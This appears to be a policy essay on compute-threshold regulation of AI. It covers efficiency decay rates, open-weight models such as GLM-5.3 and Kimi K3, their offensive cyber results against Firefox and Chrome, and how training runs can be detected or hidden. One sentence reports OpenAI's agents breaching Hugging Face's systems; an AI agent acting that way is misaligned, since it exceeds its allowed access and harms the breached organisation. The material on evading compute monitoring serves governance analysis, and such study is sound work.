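Some harms have no defence comparable to a software patch. Pilz and colleagues cite a review of military technologies in which the balance between attack and defence varied widely, with missiles probably favouring the attacker. They think biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that the spread of capable models would be unacceptable even if the leading developers stayed ahead. In such a field, defenders gain little from a stronger model, so the danger depends only on the absolute capability of the models attackers can obtain.

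### How fast a compute threshold decays

If better methods divide the compute needed for a capability by g each year, a tenfold fall takes

t = ln 10 / ln g years

This gives the number of months until a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP comes within reach of smaller runs:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Falls to 10^25 | Falls to 10^24 | Falls to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months | 75 months |
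| 6-fold | 15 months | 31 months | 46 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, California would have to lower its threshold to the European level of 10^25 operations by October 2027 to keep catching a capability that needed 10^26 operations in September 2025. If it falls sixfold a year, California would have to do so by about the beginning of 2027.

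The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises the study, which compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, which people usually round to three. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so by this study's estimate a tenfold fall in compute could take anywhere from 15 to 48 months.

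The sixfold rate that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses for modern models comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one capability score. As a check, the paper also looks for later models that reached an earlier model's score with less compute. In Epoch AI's data, for example, DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4's score 21 months later with about a sixth of the compute, which implies a gain of at least 2.9-fold per year.

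The estimated yearly gain in compute efficiency depends heavily on which models are compared. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months with an eighth of the compute, and at that pace the yearly gain would be over 4,000-fold. Most of that difference must have existed already, because the companies used different methods and Epoch's estimate for Claude is rough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that a careless comparison could give a yearly gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

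MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate of algorithmic progress. It fits a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that used the least compute for their ability, and finds that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls 16-fold to 60-fold per year. At the 16-fold rate, it falls tenfold in ten months. Unlike Ho's 2024 study, the post includes improvements in post-training.

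In the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, one reader called the result an overestimate because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and test questions leak into training data, which makes later models look more capable than they are. The reader also objected that later models are more likely to have had reasoning training. The post's author replied that reasoning training is itself progress in methods. That reply is more convincing than the objection, since a regulator worried about a capability has no reason to ignore it when it comes from post-training. But some reasoning models also use more compute at run time, and any improvement that comes from this extra compute is not a compute saving.

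Most other estimates are nearer the bottom of the range. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a gain of 2-fold to 6-fold per year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of 3-fold or 4-fold. Those three are hard to compare, because one concerns pretraining compute, another is a guess by Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of running open models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold every year, perhaps tenfold or more. It adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and suggests that better training data may account for most of the gain.

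For the third premise, the relevant rate is the rate of catching up, because a smaller developer is by definition reproducing something a larger one has already done. This favours a figure above three. A developer who can also cut its compute needs threefold by training on a stronger model's answers would need only 13 months at the threefold rate, instead of 25. The sixtyfold rate may already include some of that saving, so applying it there too could count it twice. Fifteen months is a reasonable central estimate, but it is not precise enough to plan around to the month.

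### Why the decline may slow for very small runs

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), if the compute needed to train a model falls threefold each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. Chips also get cheaper by a factor of about 1.3 per year. Together, these trends would cut the cost of training a capability at 10^26 FLOP from about $70 million to about $4 million after 25 months. Many more companies could afford that, but hardly any individuals could.

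Barnett worries that governing AI through compute would probably be impossible once one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Even an H100, which is much more powerful, performs only about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year at the rate Scher and colleagues assume. The training compute for a capability that initially takes 10^26 operations would fall to that level in about seven years if it dropped threefold annually, four and a half years if it dropped sixfold, and two years if it dropped sixtyfold. The two-year figure is hard to believe, and it shows the risk of extending a rate measured over a short period in which developers also learned to build reasoning models.

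*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a more specific reason to doubt all three figures for a single chip. It argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that save more compute in larger runs. Developers replaced an older kind of network with the Transformer, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A method of this kind might cut the compute needed by a factor of ten at 10^25 FLOP but only by a factor of two at 10^21. The evidence is partly extrapolated from small experiments. If the paper is right, capabilities may spread quickly from the largest developers to those with a tenth of the compute, but much more slowly to someone with one chip.

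### Two models of how capabilities spread

Pilz and colleagues expect large spenders to reach each new capability first and smaller ones to follow. Suppose a large developer first reaches a capability using 10^26 FLOP, while a mid-sized developer can use 10^25 and a small group 10^22. If compute budgets stay fixed and efficiency improves sixfold each year, the mid-sized developer gets the capability after 15 months and the small group after about five years. In those five years the large developer's effective compute also grows 10,000-fold, so it keeps its lead even though the others now have the original capability.

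In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues expect small developers to nearly catch up, because every model's loss approaches the same floor. The gap closes even faster for people who only run models. They assume that the size of model a user can run for a fixed price grows ninefold per year. A model ten times larger normally takes about a hundred times as much compute to train, so the user benefits from far more training compute without paying for it. This argument fits openly released models better than the one about small developers, because most people who download weights never train anything.

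The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Pilz and colleagues say that large investors keep their advantage only if performance has no ceiling. For example, programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget adds little there. Gundlach and colleagues in effect assume such a ceiling for everything a model can learn from human text.

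Small developers may be able to approach a performance ceiling on some dangerous tasks but not on others. If a harmful task has 32 steps and a model completes each one 95% of the time, it finishes the whole task 19% of the time. A model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes the whole task only 3% of the time, although the two would look similar on a test of single steps. Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect in their modeling, where the leaders' advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

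Both papers also make an exception for contests. Pilz and colleagues give the example of stock trading, where a slightly faster trader can take most of the profit. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a competitor whose compute keeps growing might keep pulling ahead, because it can look for situations its opponent has never encountered. Hacking a network that another AI is defending is a contest of this kind, but making a pathogen mostly isn't, since no opponent is trying to make the experiment fail. The argument that small models will catch up is therefore weakest when the danger depends on outperforming an opponent. When it depends on reaching a fixed level of capability, both papers agree that smaller developers eventually get there.

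### AI that speeds up AI research

Gundlach and colleagues assume that everyone benefits equally from better methods, while Pilz and colleagues think the largest investors could gain more if AI models become good enough to do research on chips or algorithms.

In Gundlach and colleagues' model, the leader gains little by improving its methods faster than everyone else. If its methods improve twice as much each year as everyone else's and none of the extra improvement spreads, the gap in loss after ten years is only about 11% wider than before. By then the small developer is so close to the lowest possible loss that the leader has hardly any room to get ahead. Automated research could upset this conclusion only by giving the leader abilities that this measure of loss doesn't capture. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data are the obvious ways to do that.

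*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives some support to Pilz and colleagues. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, and finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier. It also finds that some efficiency gains are specific to particular developers, so methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. A shared method that cuts compute tenfold would let many more developers reach an existing capability, but the leaders would still need their chips to reach the next one.

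Automated research would affect absolute and relative danger differently. If it doubled the speed of progress and the methods spread, the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in under 13 months instead of 25, and small developers would reach dangerous levels sooner. If the leading companies kept the methods secret, compute requirements would fall more slowly for everyone else and the leaders' advantage would grow. This larger advantage would help defenders if the leaders shared their models with them.

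### What open models already do in cyber security

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the short hacking tasks that AISI set in July 2026. Of the 70 tasks, 18 suit people with little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners and 8 suit experts, so the result is weak evidence about expert work. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro shared with Opus 4.5, DeepSeek cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

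On AISI's simulated company network, the open models typically stalled partway through the attack. Even these results may overstate the models' ability, because the network had no human defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

GLM-5.3 was a large improvement. Z.ai reported these scores, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*:

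| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (known vulnerabilities) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (working attacks on real flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour budget | 29 tasks | 105 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six-hour budget | 39 tasks | 130 tasks |

Z.ai says GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but trailed both on ExploitBench. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards.

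*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes the tests Anthropic then ran itself. GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 of 100 tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6 could do. In another case, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash produced a working attack from publicly known flaws, using eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 in fees.

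Both companies have a reason to make GLM-5.3 look powerful. Z.ai is selling it, and Anthropic uses it to argue that publishing the weights was dangerous. Epoch AI, which has less at stake, reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to open a web page for an attacker to read files on their computer.

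According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the open model GLM 5.3 worked for 12 to 48 hours on every Firefox release between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, it found and used an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch had spent about $100,000.

A closed model had done comparable work months earlier. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. Anthropic's success rate can't be compared with Epoch's, because Anthropic counted individual fixes and Epoch counted releases, each of which gave the model several fixes to choose from. But a model that anyone can download could do this kind of work less than half a year after the restricted model did.

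### How much compute that ability took

If GLM-5.3's pretraining compute is close to the estimated minimum of 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a rule that counted only pretraining and allowed open release below 10^25 FLOP would have let Z.ai publish the model. Z.ai says it increased post-training compute but doesn't say by how much, so the total may well be over 10^25 FLOP.

Z.ai says that cyber ability improved faster than it expected during GLM-5.3's post-training. Because GLM-5.3 kept GLM-5.2's base model, a regulator who measured that base in June could not have predicted the August result from its pretraining compute. The table of threshold decay has the same limitation because it averages over many abilities, and a developer who trains for one of them can reach a given level much sooner than the table indicates.

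Specialised models can need even less compute. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and that similar tools for predicting how a virus interacts with its host could help someone develop a biological weapon. A compute threshold low enough to cover such a model would also cover ordinary research. This is especially a problem for the tiered regime, which would let anyone download narrow models.

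### Whether the stronger model protected Firefox

Firefox is also the best test so far of relative danger, because its developers had a stronger model first. Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 security flaws and then an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 more, all of which it fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", because a model can cheaply find the flaws that attackers used to profit from, which only months of expensive human work could uncover. Other companies have had similar help through Anthropic's access programme for trusted partners, which has reportedly found over 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*.

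Months later, the open model GLM-5.3 still broke into six Firefox releases in a row. This counts against the simple version of the relative argument, in which defenders are safe as long as they have the better model. Mozilla had already found and written most of the fixes that GLM-5.3 needed. The weakness was the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Finding more flaws with a stronger model does not shorten that delay, and it may make the problem worse because each new fix gives attackers another clue.

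Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla, in response, will try to avoid exposing fixes for different layers of the browser's defences at the same time, so that an attacker who works out one flaw has less help with the next. This should make attacks harder, but nobody has yet tested by how much. Many organisations are also slower than browser users to install updates. Axios notes that their staff often have to test a fix and shut systems down to apply it.

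By contrast, GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, even with about a hundred times the money spent on one Firefox release. A well-defended program can therefore withstand an attacker with the best open model. But Epoch tested only one browser besides Firefox, and a better model might succeed where GLM-5.3 failed. Attacks on Firefox might also have been even cheaper without the 271 earlier fixes.

Defenders use open models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached its systems in July. A rule against releasing such models would take them away from some defenders as well as from attackers. Developers of closed models could make up for this by giving defenders access to better models, as Anthropic did for Mozilla, but a small hospital is less likely than a browser maker to get that access.

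### From hacking to general capability

These results show that an open model can cheaply do one kind of serious harm, against software that hundreds of millions of people could be using. Openly released models can therefore be dangerous in cyber security.

The evidence is much weaker, however, for the third premise, which is about dangerous general capability. AISI says its results support no inference about other abilities. In Epoch's test, the model had a clear target and a result that a computer could check. It would have neither when planning laboratory work or running a long operation against people who respond. On the other hand, working unsupervised for 48 hours takes more than a trick learned for a benchmark. GLM-5.3's score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of general command-line work, also rose from 4.6 to 28.3, so its post-training improved other skills besides hacking.

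Nobody knows how much compute the first generally dangerous model will take, or whether some developer has already used that much. The decay rates can only be used to estimate how long the largest developers would be the only ones with such a model. If it took 10^27 FLOP, developers limited to 10^25 would reach the same level after about two and a half years at the sixfold rate, or a little over four at the threefold rate. That might be long enough to find and fix most of the software flaws the model could exploit. Defending against a pathogen would require developing, manufacturing and distributing a vaccine or other protection in that time, and the stronger model might not be able to design one.

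## Which training runs can be seen, and who releases the results

A government can use that delay only if it knows who is training the largest models, and the delay ends when one of those developers publishes its weights. The largest training runs are hard to hide, though current law makes little use of this visibility. Runs the size of today's open models are easier to miss. Once a developer has finished training a model, chip controls cannot stop it from publishing the weights.

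### What gives a large run away

A large run needs thousands of specialised chips working together for months, and they use a lot of electricity. The table gives rough sizes for a three-month run on H100s, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. It uses an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 130 | 0.2 megawatts |
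| 10^25 | 1,300 | 2 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 13,000 | 18 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 130,000 | 180 megawatts |

Developers usually get at most half that speed from their chips, so a real run would need at least twice as many. For comparison, Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, about as much as 120 American homes use.

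Large sites already have electricity meters, and infrared imaging can pick up the heat from an undeclared data centre. But a power reading doesn't show what the computers are doing. A climate simulation can look much like a training run, and Ansari found no published study of how often this kind of detection would raise false alarms.

Cloud companies keep detailed records, including how a customer's chips were connected and how much power they drew. Classifiers using this kind of data have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. However, the customers in those tests weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically measured the accuracy against customers who are. Each company also sees only its own machines, so none would see all the work of a customer who used several providers. A developer that uses its own chips leaves no cloud records.

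A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and a few suppliers provide the memory and the manufacturing equipment. Barnett therefore thinks governments could track new chips from the factory much more easily than they could find chips already sold. But most of the computing power in those older chips is in a fairly small number of large data centres.

People can also reveal a training run. Barnett notes that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might attract attention. Bommasani and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers, who could report a run that their employer left out of its disclosures.

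The most direct method would be a meter on each chip. An H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop tamper-resistant controls, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another 4 years. Until then, a government that distrusts a developer has to combine evidence from electricity, sales and cloud records.

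### What the law does with this evidence

A developer could train a model with 10^27 FLOP under both the European and Californian laws, provided it did the required reporting, testing and security work.

President Biden's revoked order went further by requiring cloud companies to report very large clusters. Ansari thinks it showed that such reporting is practical, although nobody tested whether the reports would be complete if a customer was hiding something. The order covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at the speed used above. A developer could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months with an eighth as many chips, and the order's only check on that run would have been the developer's own report.

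Export controls can prevent a training run by denying a developer the chips. The rental rule of November 2026 can do the same for Chinese companies that use foreign data centres. Both depend on who the customer is, so an American company with the same chips and plans needs no permission.

### Where the open models fall

The table compares open models with the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (10^24 FLOP), the European threshold (10^25) and the Californian one (10^26).

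| Open-weight model | Training compute (FLOP) | Treaty limit | European threshold | Californian threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Above | Below |
| Updated DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 4.0 to 4.8 × 10^24 | Above | Below | Below |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | Above | Below | Below |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 (2026) | At least 6.8 × 10^24 | Above | Unclear | Probably below |
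| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 before post-training | Above | Probably above | Probably below |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | About 2 × 10^25 before post-training | Above | Very probably above | Probably below |

K3 is the hardest model to place above or below the European threshold because its model card, *Kimi K3*, doesn't give the amount of training data. K3 passed the threshold in pretraining only if Moonshot used more than about 16 trillion tokens, and Moonshot's previous models suggest that it did. According to *Kimi K2*, the company trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how it then trained K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images to make K2.5. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on the combined 30.5 trillion tokens takes 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for K2.5.

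If Moonshot used as much data for K3 as for its previous model, pretraining would have taken 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. To stay below the European threshold, it would have had to use about half as much data. That seems unlikely, because Moonshot complained that open developers had neglected pretraining.

K3 almost certainly didn't reach the Californian threshold in pretraining, because that would have taken about 160 trillion tokens. Moonshot could still have reached it by using more than four times as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. This is possible, since Cursor used an even larger multiple on K2.5, but there is no sign that Moonshot did so.

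Meituan's LongCat-2.0, another large Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Country News. The parameter count alone doesn't show whether the model is above or below a compute threshold.

The Californian threshold probably misses every open model in the table, while the treaty would have prohibited all of their training runs. Some of the leading open models of 2026 are above the European threshold and others are below it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10^26 because frontier training runs have grown. The higher threshold would better identify frontier models, but it would probably exempt all the open models, including GLM-5.3, which broke into Firefox.

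A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce. At the speed assumed above, DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining would take about 1,200 H100s for three months and draw less than 2 megawatts. A run twice that size would still be far less visible than one on 100,000 chips.

### Chips and governments that monitoring would miss

Smuggled chips are a particular problem because nobody keeps formal records of where they went. Outsiders may know little about which chips a company used, as the public evidence on Moonshot's K3 shows. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* says Moonshot's own disclosures point to the weaker Nvidia chips made for export and to another, unnamed supplier. AInauten's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* relays a conflicting report that the company got around American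 export controls and Chinese import controls. K3's model card says Moonshot ran some of its tests on H20s, an export version, but a company can test a model on different chips from those it used for training.

Rented chips are easier to detect because the provider has records of them. A government that can't get those records may still not see the chips, even if it is the developer's own government. Barnett would encourage small customers to rent, so that the chips stay in large data centres that officials can find. But if the American rental rule leads Chinese developers to move their training from Malaysia or Indonesia to China, the United States will probably see less of it.

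A state that expected governments to agree on a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Another might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, even if it had nothing to hide. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might work against a few uncooperative states, but not if they had enough chips for a dangerous run. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. To make hidden chips easier to find, he recommends designing new chips to work only when their location can be verified.

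Training spread over many small sites would also be harder to detect. Barnett lists several proposed responses: limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, and using intelligence agencies.

### When the developer publishes the weights

Even if a government knew about every large training run in the world, the defender's fourth premise would hold only if developers kept the resulting weights private. A shortage of compute among everyone else does not guarantee that developers will do so.

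Moonshot published K3's weights in late July 2026, eleven days after it announced the model. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model yet. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, its pretraining would have cost about $13 million in chip time, not counting experiments, failed runs or salaries. After the release, others could get the model without spending that money.

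K3 is an imperfect example of a model from a developer with ample compute. According to Krywko's *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (2026), the developer was short of chips for serving customers, which gave it a practical reason to publish the model so that other companies could host it. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) likewise says that China's openness is partly a response to export controls, since publishing lets outside developers improve a model that its makers had to build cheaply. Chip restrictions may therefore make affected developers more willing to publish the models they manage to train.

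By Epoch's rating, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model when it was released. The lag between open and closed models disappeared because Meta, which had plenty of chips, chose to publish its model, not because a trailing developer caught up.

Epoch AI says that the gap between open models and the frontier depends a lot on which companies choose to release their models openly. If OpenAI published its best model tomorrow, the lag would fall to zero even though nobody else's supply of chips had changed, because the limit in that situation is the decision to release.

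In a table of risks, Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If a developer had shared the weights with only a small group, officials might still stop the weights from spreading, but would struggle to prove that nobody had made another copy. Theft could have much the same result as publication. Even a developer that never meant to publish the weights makes many copies during training, on different machines and at different stages, and Barnett says there is no reliable way to show other governments that all of them have been deleted.

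### How many chips it takes to run Kimi K3

Barnett says a frontier model may require 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He therefore thinks a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely fit on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

Mozilla, which advocates open models, gives a less alarming picture of the largest ones. In a September report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla calls Moonshot's K3 open but says most people who have it can't run it. The weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends using at least 64 chips. Moonshot already stores most of the weights at about four bits each, so users can't easily shrink the file much further by lowering the precision.

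The two descriptions are more compatible than they seem, because a company serving many customers at once might well need 64 chips, while someone who wants K3 for a single purpose can manage with fewer. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300s. Each has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six would hold the weights and the other two would leave room for running the model. Even at five times the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler used for an H100, renting eight would cost $72 an hour. A criminal group could keep paying that, though a student probably couldn't for long.

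Eight chips are also far too few to be noticed under any of the rules described above. Even 64 would be a small fraction of the cluster that triggers the American rental rule. Barnett's contrast is somewhat exaggerated for K3, because training it probably took thousands of chips rather than tens of thousands. But running it would still take tens or hundreds of times fewer chips than training it did.

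People with less hardware have to accept a weaker model. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. By "one server" Mozilla presumably means an ordinary one, since K3's model card lists a Dell server with Nvidia's newest chips as compatible. So even after a release, compute still limits access for someone with a single chip, but it is the compute needed to run a model rather than train one.

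Most people will use K3 through a hosting company. Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* reports that a company offering the model as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its total sales exceed $20 million in any 12 months. A regulator could require hosts to screen customers and watch for misuse, which developers of closed models can also do. This would cover most users, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who runs the model on eight rented chips and has little reason to respect a licence.

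### How release policies have moved

Developers have switched both to and from open release. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, several other Chinese companies also released models openly. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, openly released its ERNIE 4.5 models and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

Meta has moved towards closed models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a July 2024 essay that open models were the way forward. Staff later reportedly discussed abandoning the open release of the largest Llama 4 model, and in April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, its first fully closed model. According to City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026), Meta's reasons included other developers' unauthorised use of Llama's architecture. But Epoch AI noted that Meta planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually. In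 July, Meta joined Nvidia, Microsoft and others in a public letter defending open models. Elon Musk's xAI had moved away from open weights before Meta did.

Alibaba has also become less open. Thorbecke, in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*, writes that it released its third proprietary model in April 2026, although its open Qwen models then accounted for more than half of the world's downloads of open models. She says the company changed because publishing a model wins attention but doesn't pay for training the next one. Moonshot's licence is a compromise between attention and funding. The company published much of the software behind K3 on permissive terms and put the weights under a stricter licence, according to research notes on the model, also titled *Kimi K3*.

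Other developers have become more open. Mozilla's September report counted 16 notable open releases, none of which included the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. In November, *K2-Horizon* (2026) presented six models with their weights, training data, code, logs and intermediate versions. The largest has 375 billion parameters, with 23 billion active for each token. It is probably below the European threshold, since reaching that would have required about 72 trillion tokens of pretraining. Its developers compared it with four other recent open models, including GLM-5.2, and say it ranks first or second on most tests of coding and autonomous work. A release like this gives other developers the method as well as the finished weights, so it helps those who lack know-how more than K3 does.

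Changes in which companies release their models follow no single trend, but money explains many of them. A company behind the leaders gains users and outside help by publishing its model, and it has less to lose than a company near the front because few customers would pay a high price for that model. If this pattern holds, the strongest models will usually stay closed. Llama 3.1 was an exception because Meta earns its money from advertising and could afford to give a leading model away.

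Governments could make this decision instead of developers. In July 2026, the White House was reportedly considering putting Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which GZERO Media says would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. The public letter was partly a response to that idea. A listing would make it legally risky for American companies to use K3, but it wouldn't remove existing copies or stop Moonshot from publishing its next model elsewhere.

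A Chinese rule would have much more effect, because most of the best open models come from Chinese companies. In a July speech, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for openness, which some observers took as a promise that the releases would continue. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi went on to call for security and control, and that Chinese law gives equal weight to development and security. He concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them. If it forbade the release of strong general models, the open tier would lose most of its leading developers at once, though K2-Horizon and a few American models would remain.
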